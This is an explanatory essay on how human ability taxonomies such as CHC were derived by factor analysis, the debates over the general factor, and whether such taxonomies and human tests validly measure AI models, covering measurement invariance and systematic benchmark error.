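# Why taxonomies of human individual differences may misdescribe machine cognition

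## Human ability taxonomies and their use in scoring AI

A taxonomy of mental abilities sorts them into categories such as reasoning, vocabulary, memory and speed. Psychologists built the best-known taxonomies by giving many tests to many people and finding which scores rise and fall together. The most widely used today is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) taxonomy, which guides the design of most of the intelligence tests that clinicians give in person. AI researchers have since used it to assess AI models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT.

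Researchers disagree about whether a list of abilities derived from differences between people fits machines at all. Much of that disagreement stems from how the list was derived, which takes a little statistics to follow.

### Correlation and the positive manifold

Suppose a few hundred people take two tests. If those who do well on one tend to do well on the other, the two scores covary, and a correlation coefficient measures how strongly. Each score is first expressed as a distance above or below the group's average on that test, in units of the group's typical spread (its standard deviation). The coefficient is the product of each person's two distances, averaged over the whole group. It lies between −1 and 1. At 1, everybody is exactly the same distance above or below the average on both tests. At 0, there is no overall tendency, and below 0, people who do well on one test tend to do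 badly on the other.

A correlation between two tests describes a group of people, because a single person who takes both has only two scores. If everyone in the group gets the same score on a test, that test cannot correlate with anything, however much thinking it requires.

The observation behind the field dates from 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman published data from a boys' preparatory school. He had examination results in classics, French, English and mathematics, a ranking of the boys' musical talent, and his own measurements of how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. All fifteen correlations among the six measures were positive. The highest was .83, between classics and French. The lowest was .40, between pitch discrimination and musical talent, which correlated more strongly with classics (.63). Only thirty-three boys took the pitch test, and for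 his main figures Spearman kept only the twenty-two who had music lessons. From this small sample he drew the sweeping conclusion that different branches of intellectual work correlate because they all draw, to varying degrees, on one common function or group of functions. He left open what that function might be.

The pattern has held up far better than a sample of that size would suggest. Psychologists now use the term "positive manifold" for the finding that scores on all the tests in a battery correlate positively. Kyllonen's OECD chapter, *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, describes it as universal across cognitive tests and gives the example of the OECD's PISA school tests, where scores in different subjects correlate at .8 to .9. A single general ability is one of several rival explanations for the positive manifold.

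### How factor analysis works

Fifty tests yield 1,225 pairwise correlations, too many to interpret by eye. Factor analysis, a statistical method, accounts for them with a few unobserved variables, called factors. Each test has a loading on each factor, a number that measures how strongly the test is related to that factor.

Four tests are enough to show the method. Imagine that a large group of people take a vocabulary test, a general knowledge test, a set of figure matrices (grids of patterns with one missing, which the test-taker must supply) and a set of number series to complete, with these results:

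| | Vocabulary | General knowledge | Figure matrices | Number series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | – | .6 | .3 | .3 |
| General knowledge | .6 | – | .3 | .3 |
| Figure matrices | .3 | .3 | – | .6 |
| Number series | .3 | .3 | .6 | – |

A single factor cannot account for the correlations in this table. If one factor lay behind all four tests and nothing else linked them, the correlation between any two tests would equal the product of their loadings. Call the loadings a, b, c and d, in the order of the table. Vocabulary and general knowledge would correlate at ab, and matrices and series at cd, so the product of those two correlations would be abcd. Multiplying the correlation of vocabulary with matrices (ac) by that of general knowledge with series (bd) would also give abcd. In the table, the first product is .36 and the second is .09, so no choice of loadings fits. Spearman's school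 subjects come much closer to fitting a single factor, since classics–French times English–mathematics gives .53 and classics–English times French–mathematics gives .52.

Two factors fit the invented table, one underlying vocabulary and general knowledge and the other underlying matrices and series. Tests in the same pair correlate at .6, so their loadings must multiply to .6. If the loadings are equal, each is the square root of .6, about .77. The correlation between tests from different pairs is the product of their loadings, again .6, times the correlation between the factors. Since tests from different pairs correlate at .3, the factors must correlate at .5.

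The two factors now correlate positively with each other, so one can apply the same procedure to them. A general factor on which both load at about .71 (the square root of .5) reproduces their correlation. Each test's loading on the general factor is then .77 times .71, or about .55. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in test scores that the factor accounts for. The general factor accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation in each test, and what is left of the verbal or reasoning factor accounts for another 30. The remaining 40 per cent is specific to the individual test and includes chance error.

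The arithmetic doesn't require that last step, because two correlated factors with no general factor above them reproduce the table exactly as well. The Chicago psychologist L. L. Thurstone recognized this problem in *The Vectors of Mind* (1934), where he compared choosing factors to describing the acceleration of a particle. He argued that a physicist can use one force or three forces along three axes, whichever is more convenient, and that it makes no sense to ask how many there "really" are. He allowed that data can rule out some descriptions, as the four-test table rules out a single factor. With eight broad factors, say, the data also test the general factor to some extent, because its eight loadings have to reproduce 28 correlations, but several descriptions often still fit.

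### From Spearman to the CHC taxonomy

Thurstone used his more general method to look for several abilities where Spearman had stressed one. He and Thelma Gwinn Thurstone gave sixty tests to eighth-grade pupils, and in *Factorial Studies of Intelligence* (1941) they counted six abilities as well established by then: verbal comprehension, word fluency, spatial imagination, number, memorising and induction (finding the rule behind a series, for instance). Some of the distinctions were finer than common sense would draw. A synonyms test in which pupils ticked the right word loaded .68 on verbal comprehension and almost nothing on word fluency. A test in which they wrote three synonyms for an easy word loaded .51 on word fluency and nothing on verbal comprehension.

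In the same monograph, the Thurstones warned that what a test measures depends on who takes it. A vocabulary test, they wrote, may measure verbal comprehension among schoolchildren but something else, perhaps speed of perception, among college graduates who all know the words. They also found that their six abilities correlated with one another, so a general factor reappeared above them, which they thought might be Spearman's.

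Raymond Cattell, a former student of Spearman, and John Horn divided general ability into fluid and crystallised ability. Fluid ability is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised ability is knowledge absorbed from schooling and culture. In the worked example, the matrices and series would represent fluid ability, and the two verbal tests would represent crystallised ability. The two abilities correlate strongly across people, but fluid ability peaks earlier in life. Kyllonen recounts that Horn and his co-workers later expanded the scheme to eight broad abilities and about eighty narrow ones.

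By then the literature held hundreds of studies with different tests, samples and names for factors. In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), John Carroll used a common procedure to reanalyse 460 datasets from almost a century of research. A computer could not determine whether a "reasoning" factor from one study was the same as an "induction" factor from another, so he decided largely by informed judgement of what the tests contained. Horn compared the result to Mendeleev's periodic table.

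The joint name came later. In *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, McGrew (2023) says that the test author Richard Woodcock persuaded Horn and Carroll to accept it in 1999, because one publisher was preparing two test batteries and their overlapping teams needed a common vocabulary. Horn and Carroll never agreed to merge their theories, and the label came to annoy both men. McGrew, who worked with them, now prefers the plural "CHC theories."

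The taxonomy usually has three levels. The general factor is at the top. The second level contains broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, comprehension-knowledge (crystallised ability), short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed. Carroll's version has eight broad abilities, and a later CHC list, which also covers touch, smell and movement, has sixteen. The lowest level contains about eighty narrow abilities, each close to a particular kind of test. Short-term memory, for example, includes memory span, which testers measure by having people repeat a list of unrelated words in order, and working memory, which they measure by having people repeat a string of digits backwards.

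### What psychologists still dispute

Cattell, Horn and Carroll, after whom the taxonomy is named, disagreed about the top of its hierarchy. Carroll accepted a general factor. Horn held that it was a statistical abstraction and did not correspond to any ability or process in the brain. Cattell took a position in between, proposing several general capacities instead of one.

Carroll and McGrew tried to settle the matter using scores from 1,618 people aged 14 to 19 on 46 tests. They began the analysis in 2003, a few weeks before Carroll's death, and McGrew completed it in 2022. All 46 tests loaded on a general factor, with loadings from .25 to .86, and McGrew concludes that Carroll's model describes the data better than Horn's. This is good evidence about the scores, but it does little to answer Horn's deeper objection, because a general factor can appear in every analysis without corresponding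 to anything in a person's mind. McGrew himself distinguishes finding a general factor from showing that it represents something real, and he notes that Carroll, who supported the general factor, conceded in print that it might be "merely a mathematical artifact".

Critics have also challenged the broad abilities. In *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory* (2019), Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom question how much support the tests built on the taxonomy have. Their article appeared in a journal issue of critiques, and Kyllonen summarizes the complaints: the taxonomy contains more abilities than the evidence justifies, the broad factors overlap heavily, and the general factor often accounts for so much of the variation in scores that a profile of separate abilities adds little.

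The evidence for the CHC taxonomy has also been called circular, because the Woodcock–Johnson tests were designed to fit the taxonomy and their data were then cited in its favour. McGrew grants this for the early years but considers it moot now, citing a later analysis of six test batteries and more than 3,900 people in which the CHC classification held for 65 of 66 tests. He has a stake in the question because he worked on the Woodcock–Johnson tests, but results from six batteries are much harder to explain away than results from one.

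A rival hierarchy with verbal, perceptual and image-rotation factors under the general one fits some datasets slightly better. But Wendy Johnson, who helped develop it, has written that it captures the real divisions in human ability no better than Carroll's does, because factor analysis can return only what researchers put into it. The CHC taxonomy is therefore adequate for describing people's test scores, though researchers dispute the general factor at its top and some of the boundaries between its abilities are doubtful.

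### From people to AI models

Kyllonen wrote his chapter for an OECD project to compare what AI and robots can do with what jobs require. He argued for a human taxonomy mainly as a way to choose tasks. Anyone who assembles a set of tests for machines has to justify the selection, and a century of research on people provides a basis for doing so. He recommended selecting tests at the level of broad abilities, with some changes. He doubted that tests of processing speed, which are mostly easy reasoning or vocabulary questions with a time limit, would reveal much about a machine. He was nearly as doubtful about tests of hearing and of memory for arbitrary lists. He wanted to add emotional intelligence and collaboration.

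The most prominent attempt so far keeps closer to the original. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as AI that can equal or surpass a well-educated adult in the breadth of its abilities and in its skill at them. To make this testable they take ten domains from the broad abilities of CHC, each with narrower abilities and sample questions. (Google DeepMind has drawn up a list of ten cognitive faculties for a similar purpose.)

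| Domain | Nearest broad ability in CHC | A task for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Comprehension-knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete |
| Reading and writing | Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text |
| Mathematics | Quantitative knowledge | Solve a word problem about pens |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Fluid reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback |
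| Working memory | Short-term memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list |
| Long-term memory storage | Long-term storage and retrieval | Recall an address the user gave earlier in the day |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Long-term storage and retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible |
| Visual processing | Visual processing | Pick out the rotated copy of a shape |
| Auditory processing | Auditory processing | Judge whether two nonsense words rhyme |
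| Speed | Processing speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute |

The fit is close but not exact. The split between storing and retrieving memories follows a recent proposal for revising CHC. Other entries were clearly added for machines, such as avoiding hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), generating images and the quality of a synthetic voice. The authors leave out smell, touch and bodily movement because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. The same taxonomy can evidently lead to rather different tests. Kyllonen had thought working memory, long-term storage, hearing and speed were of little use for machines, but here each has its own domain.

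Hendrycks and colleagues, who include McGrew, give three reasons for starting from CHC. They argue that a fixed list of abilities would stop people from changing what they mean by AGI each time machines master another task. They also argue that a definition must be based on humans, the only existing example of general intelligence. Finally, they consider CHC the best validated account of human intelligence, because it distils more than a century of factor analysis and nearly all the major clinical tests now follow it, explicitly or implicitly. They refer readers to critics of CHC, including Canivez and Youngstrom.

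Their remaining reason is that broad, everyday tasks can hide a model's weaknesses, because the model may use a strength to compensate for them. Psychologists have spent decades making tests that isolate one ability at a time. The main example is memory. A model that can take in a very long text at once can read all of a project's documents together and so appear to remember the project, but it can't answer questions about yesterday's conversation once that text is gone. This is a sound argument for testing abilities separately, and it would hold for any list that separated storage from short-term capacity, whatever the list's source.

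Hendrycks and colleagues write as though the taxonomy's headings were components of an AI system. They want to find out whether AI systems possess the "underlying" narrow abilities that humans have. They describe low scores as defects in a system's "cognitive machinery" and compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts. On the project's website, they group the domains under acquired knowledge, perception, central executive and output, much like the parts of a processor.

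Carroll was cautious about inferring mental processes from correlations between test scores, even in people. He wrote that if scores on two tests did not correlate, the processes behind them were probably different, but he was much more reluctant to infer that the processes were the same when scores did correlate. Applying the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) taxonomy to machines requires a further inference, because none of the correlations behind it came from machines.

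A taxonomy of human abilities could therefore describe fairly well which tasks a model passes and still leave two questions open. The first is whether it describes the processes inside the model that produce its answers. The second is whether it describes how models differ from one another, which would require scores to fall into the same groups across many models as they do across people.

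## Why differences between people need not reveal how a mind works

Psychologists had doubts about inferring mental processes from test scores long before anyone gave the tests to a machine. In 1957 Lee Cronbach divided scientific psychology into two disciplines, one that studies the general processes by which people produce answers and one that studies how people differ. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) still see that division between research on cognition and research on intelligence.

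The CHC taxonomy belongs to the study of how people differ. Anyone who treats its factors as parts of a mind is applying a result from that discipline to the study of how minds work, which can lead to mistakes even when all the minds are human.

### What everybody has equally

Every healthy adult who sits a vocabulary test can see the page, understand the instruction to pick a synonym and remember it until the end of the question. Anyone who couldn't do these things would score nothing. But if everyone in the group does them equally well, these abilities add the same amount to every score and leave the correlations between tests unchanged. Factors are derived from those correlations, so no factor can represent an ability that doesn't vary, however essential it is.

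Cars illustrate this more clearly than minds because people know what is inside a car. In *g, a Statistical Myth*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007) describes a factor analysis of ten attributes of different car models. Two factors accounted for 83 per cent of the variation. The first amounted to size, since price, engine size, length, weight and turning radius went up together while fuel economy went down. The second ran from minivans to sports cars. Both are fair summaries of how cars differ, but neither is a physical part of a car, and the brakes, which every model has, don't appear in either.

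An AI benchmark (a standard set of test questions for models) likewise becomes useless for factor analysis once the leading models get nearly everything right, because their scores no longer vary (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). The models still have whatever skill the questions require.

One answer is to test a wider range of people. Children, very old people and patients with brain injuries differ in abilities that healthy adults all have, so including them can reveal abilities that a narrower sample would miss. But the list of factors then depends on who is in the sample, as the Thurstones saw when they considered giving their vocabulary test to college graduates. In *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, Thomson (1951) thought it conceivable that natural selection had determined which factors are left to find, though he did not expect factors to change much between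 ordinary studies. A wider sample still cannot reveal an ability that all human beings have to the same degree.

### Thomson's sampling model

Quite different mechanisms can produce the same correlations between test scores. Godfrey Thomson, a psychologist at Edinburgh, spent nearly forty years demonstrating one example. He showed that tests can correlate in exactly the pattern Spearman attributed to a general factor even if no single general ability produces it.

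Suppose a mind is made up of 100 small elements, which Thomson called bonds. He left open what they were, and some might be inherited and others learned. He suggested picturing them as pathways between nerve cells. People differ in how strong each element is. The elements are independent, so a person who is strong in one is no more likely than anyone else to be strong in another. Each test draws on some of the elements, and a person's score is found by adding up how strong those elements are in that person.

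Suppose that one test uses 50 elements and another uses 40, both picked at random. Each of the 40 has an even chance of being among the 50, so on average the tests share 20. If every element has a variance of 1, the variances of independent elements simply add up, to 50 for the first test and 40 for the second. Only the shared elements make the two scores rise and fall together, so their covariance is 20. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

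20 / √(50 × 40) = 20 / 44.7 = .45

Suppose instead that a single common factor underlies both tests, with loadings of √.5 (about .71) for the first and √.4 (about .63) for the second. The correlation is the product of the loadings, √.2, which is again about .45.

The match does not depend on the particular numbers. If two tests use fractions p and q of N elements, they share pqN elements on average, so their correlation is pqN / √(pN × qN), which simplifies to √p × √q. Each test therefore behaves as if it had a loading on one factor, equal to the square root of the fraction of elements it uses. If a third test uses 30 elements and a fourth uses 20, the battery passes the check that the table of four tests in the previous section failed. The correlation between the first and second tests times the correlation between the third and fourth is .11, and so is the first–third correlation times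 the second–fourth correlation.

In any particular case the overlap will differ from its average, so the two products will differ a little too. Thomson calculated this difference for a mind with six elements and four tests that used five, four, three and two of those elements. It averaged zero, with a standard deviation of .20. When he doubled the number of elements in the mind and in each test, the standard deviation fell to .13. It keeps shrinking as the number of elements grows, and Thomson estimated that a brain has about ten billion nerve cells.

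Real test batteries require several factors, which the model can also produce. Thomson supposed that elements might form sub-pools, such as a verbal one. Tests that draw on the same sub-pool share more elements with each other than with other tests, so a group factor appears alongside the general one. He took the small number of factors in most studies as a sign that the mind has hardly any fixed structure, since almost any elements can combine for almost any task. He also noticed that batteries tended to require more factors for adults than for children, and thought that education and work had probably imposed a structure that young minds lack.

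Shalizi adds that when all the correlations are positive, the algebra guarantees a general factor, so finding one is not a discovery. The algebra does not guarantee that the factor accounts for much of the variation, but a large share is not surprising either. He had a computer generate a thousand tables of random positive correlations among five imaginary tests. A single factor accounted for 47 per cent of the variation on average, compared with about a third in real intelligence tests. When he kept the random correlations below .5, the figure fell to 29 per cent. The share seems to depend mostly on how high the correlations are, and is weak evidence of what produced them.

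Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of Gs*, defends Spearman against Thomson. Thomson's elements can contribute to any test, so in Tredoux's view each of them is already a small piece of general ability. The fraction of elements that a test uses is the same quantity as Spearman's squared loading, and the "laws of chance" that Thomson invoked add nothing once one takes averages. Tredoux also points out that Thomson wrote in his obituary of Spearman that there probably was a general factor.

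The result does follow from assuming a common stock of elements, as Tredoux says, but a stock of independent elements is a very different mechanism from a single quantity. If Spearman's general ability fell, performance would suffer on every test that loads on it. Losing one of Thomson's elements would affect only the tests that use it and leave the other elements unchanged. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, conclude that the two models are statistically indistinguishable yet offer radically different interpretations of how the brain works. A general factor in test scores therefore does not show which mechanism produced it.

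*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (Shalizi, 2010) suggests, as an idea for future work, another feature of the scores that might still distinguish the models. With fewer factors than tests, people's scores without chance error must lie on a flat surface inside the space of all possible scores, whereas a large number of elements seems to impose no such limit.

### Mutualism and process overlap

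Shalizi says he doesn't mean thousands of independent abilities to be a serious model of how thought works. *g a statistical myth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reasonably calls for an at least somewhat credible theory of thinking that contains nothing resembling a general ability and still fits the data. Psychologists have proposed two main candidates.

The first is mutualism, which van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) introduce in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* with an example about lakes. Suppose a survey finds that lakes with better water also have more plants and more kinds of animals. Factor analysis would yield a general factor of lake quality. But a biologist could explain the pattern by the way the parts of a lake support one another, with no single underlying cause.

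In their model of the mind, separate processes such as memory and reasoning each grow during childhood and help the others to grow. Better short-term memory makes it easier to develop good strategies, for instance, and good strategies make memory more efficient. For each process i, the rate of growth is

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of process i, aᵢ sets how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the level at which it would stop growing without the other processes, for example because of the size of the brain systems involved. The first term describes growth that slows as the process nears that limit. The second adds the growth due to every other process j, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of j's effect on i.

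When growth stops, the left-hand side is zero, and the equation reduces to xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. The level of each mature process equals its own limit plus what the others contribute. If two processes help each other with a strength of .25, the first is proportional to K₁ + .25K₂ and the second to K₂ + .25K₁. If their limits are independent and vary equally across people, the processes correlate at (2 × .25) / (1 + .25²), or .47, solely because they help each other. With many processes and mostly positive links, a positive manifold appears, and a general factor with it.

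In this model, people differ in their limits and growth rates, but the strengths of the links are the same for everybody. The links produce the general factor by turning independent differences into correlated ones. A researcher who looked for something that high scorers have more of would miss this mechanism, because it doesn't vary between people.

Van der Maas and colleagues preferred this model to Thomson's partly because of three objections from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. First, some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor, though a narrow test should use few elements. Second, some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while two that look similar, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas under sampling we would expect a general decline.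 The third objection is weaker if the elements are grouped into sub-pools. The first two assume that we can tell how many elements a test uses, and which ones, by looking at it.

The second candidate, the process overlap theory of Kovacs and Conway (2016), is closer to Thomson's view. It holds that every test draws on several processes. Some are general-purpose, such as directing attention, and others handle only one kind of material. Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) explain how this yields a hierarchy. All tests draw on the same pool of general-purpose processes, so they all correlate positively. Two verbal tests also share verbal processes, so they correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a spatial test, which produces a verbal factor.

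Kovacs and Conway (2019) treat IQ as an index of many specific abilities. Thomson made a similar comparison in an earlier edition of his book, writing that factors might be no more real than an average or a cost-of-living index. Such an index is useful, and it rises when rents rise, but it doesn't cause rents to rise. Kovacs and Conway call explaining good test results by a high general factor an "illusion of explanation," because the seemingly psychological explanation is only statistical.

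Some researchers who favor factor theories don't see this as an attack. Schneider and McGrew (2019), two of the main contributors to CHC, called process overlap theory a milestone achievement in the title of their comment. *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016) also treats the theory as support for g theory. One can accept the CHC taxonomy as a description of how scores covary and leave the mechanism open. The objection doesn't require mutualism or process overlap to be true. As long as both could produce the observed correlations, we can't infer from the correlations that a single ability produced them.

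### The structure within one person

A pattern that holds across people may also fail to hold within any one of them. Good typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, so across typists speed and accuracy go together. But any one typist who speeds up makes more mistakes. Someone who had only the data on differences between typists would wrongly advise a typist to speed up in order to make fewer mistakes.

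The psychologist Peter Molenaar has framed the issue in terms of ergodicity, a condition under which variation between people has the same structure as variation within a person over time. Ergodicity requires that everyone's scores vary in the same way over time (homogeneity) and that the averages, variances and correlations of those scores stay constant (stationarity). People learn, tire and get bored, so their scores on a repeated test are unlikely to be stationary, and there is no particular reason to expect homogeneity.

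Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden also argued in 2003 that data on differences between people do not by themselves show what causes one person's answers. Such data may support the claim that Anna outscores Ben because she has more of some ability. They do not show that a quantity of that ability exists in Anna and produces her answers, or that her scores would change together if it changed, because those claims need data on Anna herself.

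Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) collected such data for *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*. They paid 101 adults aged 20 to 31 to each take nine tests on about a hundred days over roughly six months. Three tests measured perceptual speed (deciding whether two strings of letters are identical, for example), three measured memory for lists and locations, and three measured working memory (for example, holding four digits in mind while adding to them and subtracting from them). The researchers adjusted how long the material stayed on screen for each participant so that the memory tasks were neither too hard nor too easy. The same people also took the tests before and after the hundred days, which gave ordinary correlations between people for comparison.

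The team then calculated each participant's day-to-day correlations among the nine scores and measured how far this table of correlations was from the table for differences between people. The distance is the information lost when one table is used in place of the other, and it is zero if the tables are identical. For comparison, the team also made two altered versions of the between-person table. One made the three abilities completely unrelated, as in a strict reading of Thurstone, and the other merged them into one, as in a strict reading of Spearman.

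| Compared with the correlations between people before the daily sessions | Distance |
|---|---|
| The three abilities made unrelated | 0.80 |
| Expected from chance alone if daily scores followed the same pattern | 0.85 |
| A participant's daily scores, on average | 5.90 |
| A participant's daily scores with long-term trends removed, on average | 5.67 |
| The three abilities merged into one | 11.36 |

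All 101 participants differed from the between-person pattern by more than chance would explain. They also differed from one another, by an average distance of 6.84. Improvement through practice seems to explain little of the gap from the between-person pattern, since removing the long-term trends hardly reduced it, though doing so did bring the participants closer to one another (3.01).

Schmiedek and colleagues tried to predict a person's score on one task on a given day from that person's other eight scores that day. The predictions were most accurate when they used correlations among that person's own scores. With trends removed, for almost all the tasks, predictions based on correlations across people were no better than guessing the person's usual score.

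Part of the hierarchy also appears within people. When the researchers averaged everyone's daily correlations, a model with three abilities under a general factor fitted well, and the general factor coincided with working memory, as it did between people. Of the results here, this one best supports the view that factors describe minds. But the general factor was much less prominent than it was between people, and with trends removed, perceptual speed was almost unrelated to it (a loading of −.06, against .27 between people). The average may also describe very few individuals, because people differed so much.

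The study has limits. Its nine tasks cover a small part of the CHC taxonomy and include no standard reasoning test, and a good or bad mood may affect some tasks more than others. A hundred sessions also changed what the tests measured. The working memory tasks correlated at .82 to .96 with a separate measure of reasoning at the start, but at only .50 to .68 by the end. Daily fluctuations also don't fully reveal the mechanism, because they can't show a process that works equally well every day, just as comparisons between people can't show an ability that everyone shares equally. But the data do rule out, at least for these tasks, using correlations between people as a substitute for correlations within a person. Schmiedek and colleagues don't think this threatens the use of between-person factors for prediction and selection, for example in schools or at work.

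### Evidence that factors have real causes

Something must make people's scores covary, and defenders of a causal reading have a good deal of evidence beyond the correlations within any one battery. Krakauer notes, for example, that general factors from independently constructed batteries correlate at more than .95, and that the general factor predicts education, job performance and health. The factor evidently measures something stable that matters in people's lives. But an index could also correlate this highly across batteries and predict these outcomes. In Thomson's model, two batteries that each drew on 95 per cent of the elements would produce totals that correlated at .95.

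Van der Maas and colleagues accept that there is ample evidence that processing speed, working memory, brain size and other proposed causes play a major role in intelligence, but report that none of them is generally accepted as the single cause of the general factor.

The evidence from ageing is better, though it supports the broad abilities more than the general one. Fluid and crystallised ability peak at different ages, which would be odd if exactly the same influences governed both, so at least some of their causes must be separate. This doesn't show that each ability is a single process, because a sub-pool of elements that aged faster than the rest would give the same result. One explanation Kyllonen mentions for the strong correlation between the two abilities is that students use reasoning to build their verbal knowledge. In that case one ability strengthens the other, much as in mutualism,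 and the correlation doesn't require a common cause.

Brain injuries give more direct evidence about mechanisms, because they change something inside a person. If an injury destroys one ability and spares the rest, the brain must have parts that can fail separately, which is hard to explain with a single general ability. But those parts need not match the factors. Some stroke patients can still write but can no longer read, even what they have just written, yet reading and writing correlate so closely across healthy people that CHC puts them under a single broad ability.

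Genetic studies find that people's scores on the general factor are partly heritable. Shalizi argues that this can't decide between the explanations. It is consistent with the sampling model, because genes that influence the strength of each independent element also influence any sum of elements, including the test scores and the general factor computed from them. Van der Maas and colleagues say that mutualism can even account for the rise in the heritability of the general factor as people grow up. Genetic studies are also limited in what they can reveal about processes within a person. Schmiedek and colleagues point out that gene variants differ between people but not within one, so they can contribute to variation between people without contributing to variation within a person.

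A more direct test would be to improve an ability and see whether scores rise on all the tests that load on it. Schmiedek and colleagues cite training research in which practice on one task did not reliably improve performance on other tasks that correlate with it across people. This is only weak evidence against a simple causal reading, because practice may teach people tricks that help with that task alone and leave any underlying ability unchanged.

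## Why a human ability structure may not carry over to machines

Even if the CHC factors corresponded to real abilities in people, using them to describe AI models would still mean applying results from one population to another. Psychologists face the same problem when they give adults' tests to children, or use a test from one country in another. They check for measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to the ability in the same way in both populations.

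### Measurement invariance

The usual model of a test score is

x = τ + λξ + ε

Here x is the score and ξ is the test-taker's ability. The intercept τ is the expected score at an ability of zero. The loading λ, in raw units, is the number of points that one more unit of ability adds to the score. Everything else that affects the score, such as luck or a knack for that particular test, goes into ε.

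*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict definition of invariance that William Meredith published in 1993. It requires that test-takers with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. One group may still score higher on average, but only because it has more of the ability.

In practice researchers test for invariance in stages, and each stage keeps the requirements of the one before.

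| Grade | What must match in the two populations | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of factors, and which tests load on each | The general pattern only |
| Metric | The loadings (λ) | How strongly the ability relates to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts (τ) | Average levels of the ability |
| Strict | The spread of ε | Average levels, from equally precise scores |

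Imagine a reasoning test with τ = 5 and λ = 2 among people, but τ = 9 and λ = 0.5 among AI models. If we ignore ε, the ability behind a score is (x − τ)/λ:

| Score | Ability of a person | Ability of a model |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 11 | 3 | 4 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 6 |

If a person and a model both score 10, the person has more ability, but a model that scores 11 has more ability than a person who scores 11 or even 12. If the loadings had both been 2 and only the intercepts had differed, an extra point would have meant half a unit more ability in both populations, but a model would have been two units less able than a person with the same score.

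A model's ability of 4 is greater than a person's 3 only if the two numbers are on the same scale. Abilities have no natural zero or unit, so researchers have to choose them. With only this one test, they could restate every model's ability as 2 plus a quarter of the old figure. A model that scored 11 would then have an ability of 3, the same as a person who scored 11, and the difference between the populations would disappear without any change in the scores.

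Researchers can use a second test to check whether that rescaling is legitimate. If the second test's loading is 1 among people and 0.25 among models, the same rescaling makes the loadings of both tests match. If its loading is 1 in both populations, no single rescaling can make both tests match. Researchers therefore need several tests, and they have to assume that people and models share an ability for the tests to measure and that at least one test works the same way in both.

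### The case against human tests for machines

Sühr and colleagues dispute that last assumption. They see a psychological test as a measuring instrument that its makers have calibrated on a particular population. The makers start from a theory of what they want to measure, write questions for a certain kind of person, try them out on a sample and keep those with suitable loadings. The scores are meaningful only after this process, and only for members of that population.

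Sühr and colleagues describe two ways in which inferring a trait from test scores can fail for an AI model. The first is population mismatch, where the loadings that relate test items to the trait were estimated from people and may be different in models. The second is construct mismatch, where models may not have the trait at all, at least in its human form, because psychologists derived it from the behaviour of beings with bodies and social lives. The test will still produce a score. Sühr and colleagues compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead.

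Invariance can also fail between models. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on legal questions could raise a model's average considerably, but that would not mean its general intelligence had risen. The same average can therefore mean different things in models with different training.

This argument puts the burden of proof on whoever interprets the scores, which seems right, but it doesn't show that ability tests fail in models. How much the argument matters also depends on the claim being made. Hendrycks and colleagues need invariance wherever they treat a score as an amount of some underlying ability, but not to say that a system failed to recall an address from earlier in the day. Sühr and colleagues likewise accept using benchmarks to rank models on a set of tasks.

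Researchers have tried using language models (AI models that produce text) in place of students to test exam questions. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that the models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests. The difficulty values can also be far off. In one example, the typical error was 1.90, although the questions' difficulty ranged only from −2 to 2.

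The difference in the order of difficulty is the more informative result. Invariance allows for a more able group finding every question easier. But if a single ability underlies a set of questions with equal loadings, their order of difficulty should be the same in both groups.

### Errors that do not average out

Classical test theory, the oldest statistical account of test scores, treats a score as a true score plus random error. A student may be tired one day and lucky the next, but the errors average out to zero and are unrelated to the student's ability. Over enough equivalent tests, the student's average score approaches the true score.

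Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that AI systems violate this assumption, because many of their errors are systematic. They suggest a more realistic model:

score = ability on the question + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

Settings include "temperature", which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Context includes the developer's standing instructions and any earlier conversation.

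Suppose a model would answer 70 per cent of questions correctly on average across all reasonable wordings, but a benchmark's format lowers its score by 8 points. It will score about 62 per cent whether the benchmark has a hundred questions or ten thousand. Benchmark developers usually write only one version of each question, and versions by the same team tend to share a style, so adding questions doesn't remove the error. In the equation for test scores, this shift changes τ, so invariance can fail between two runs of a single model.

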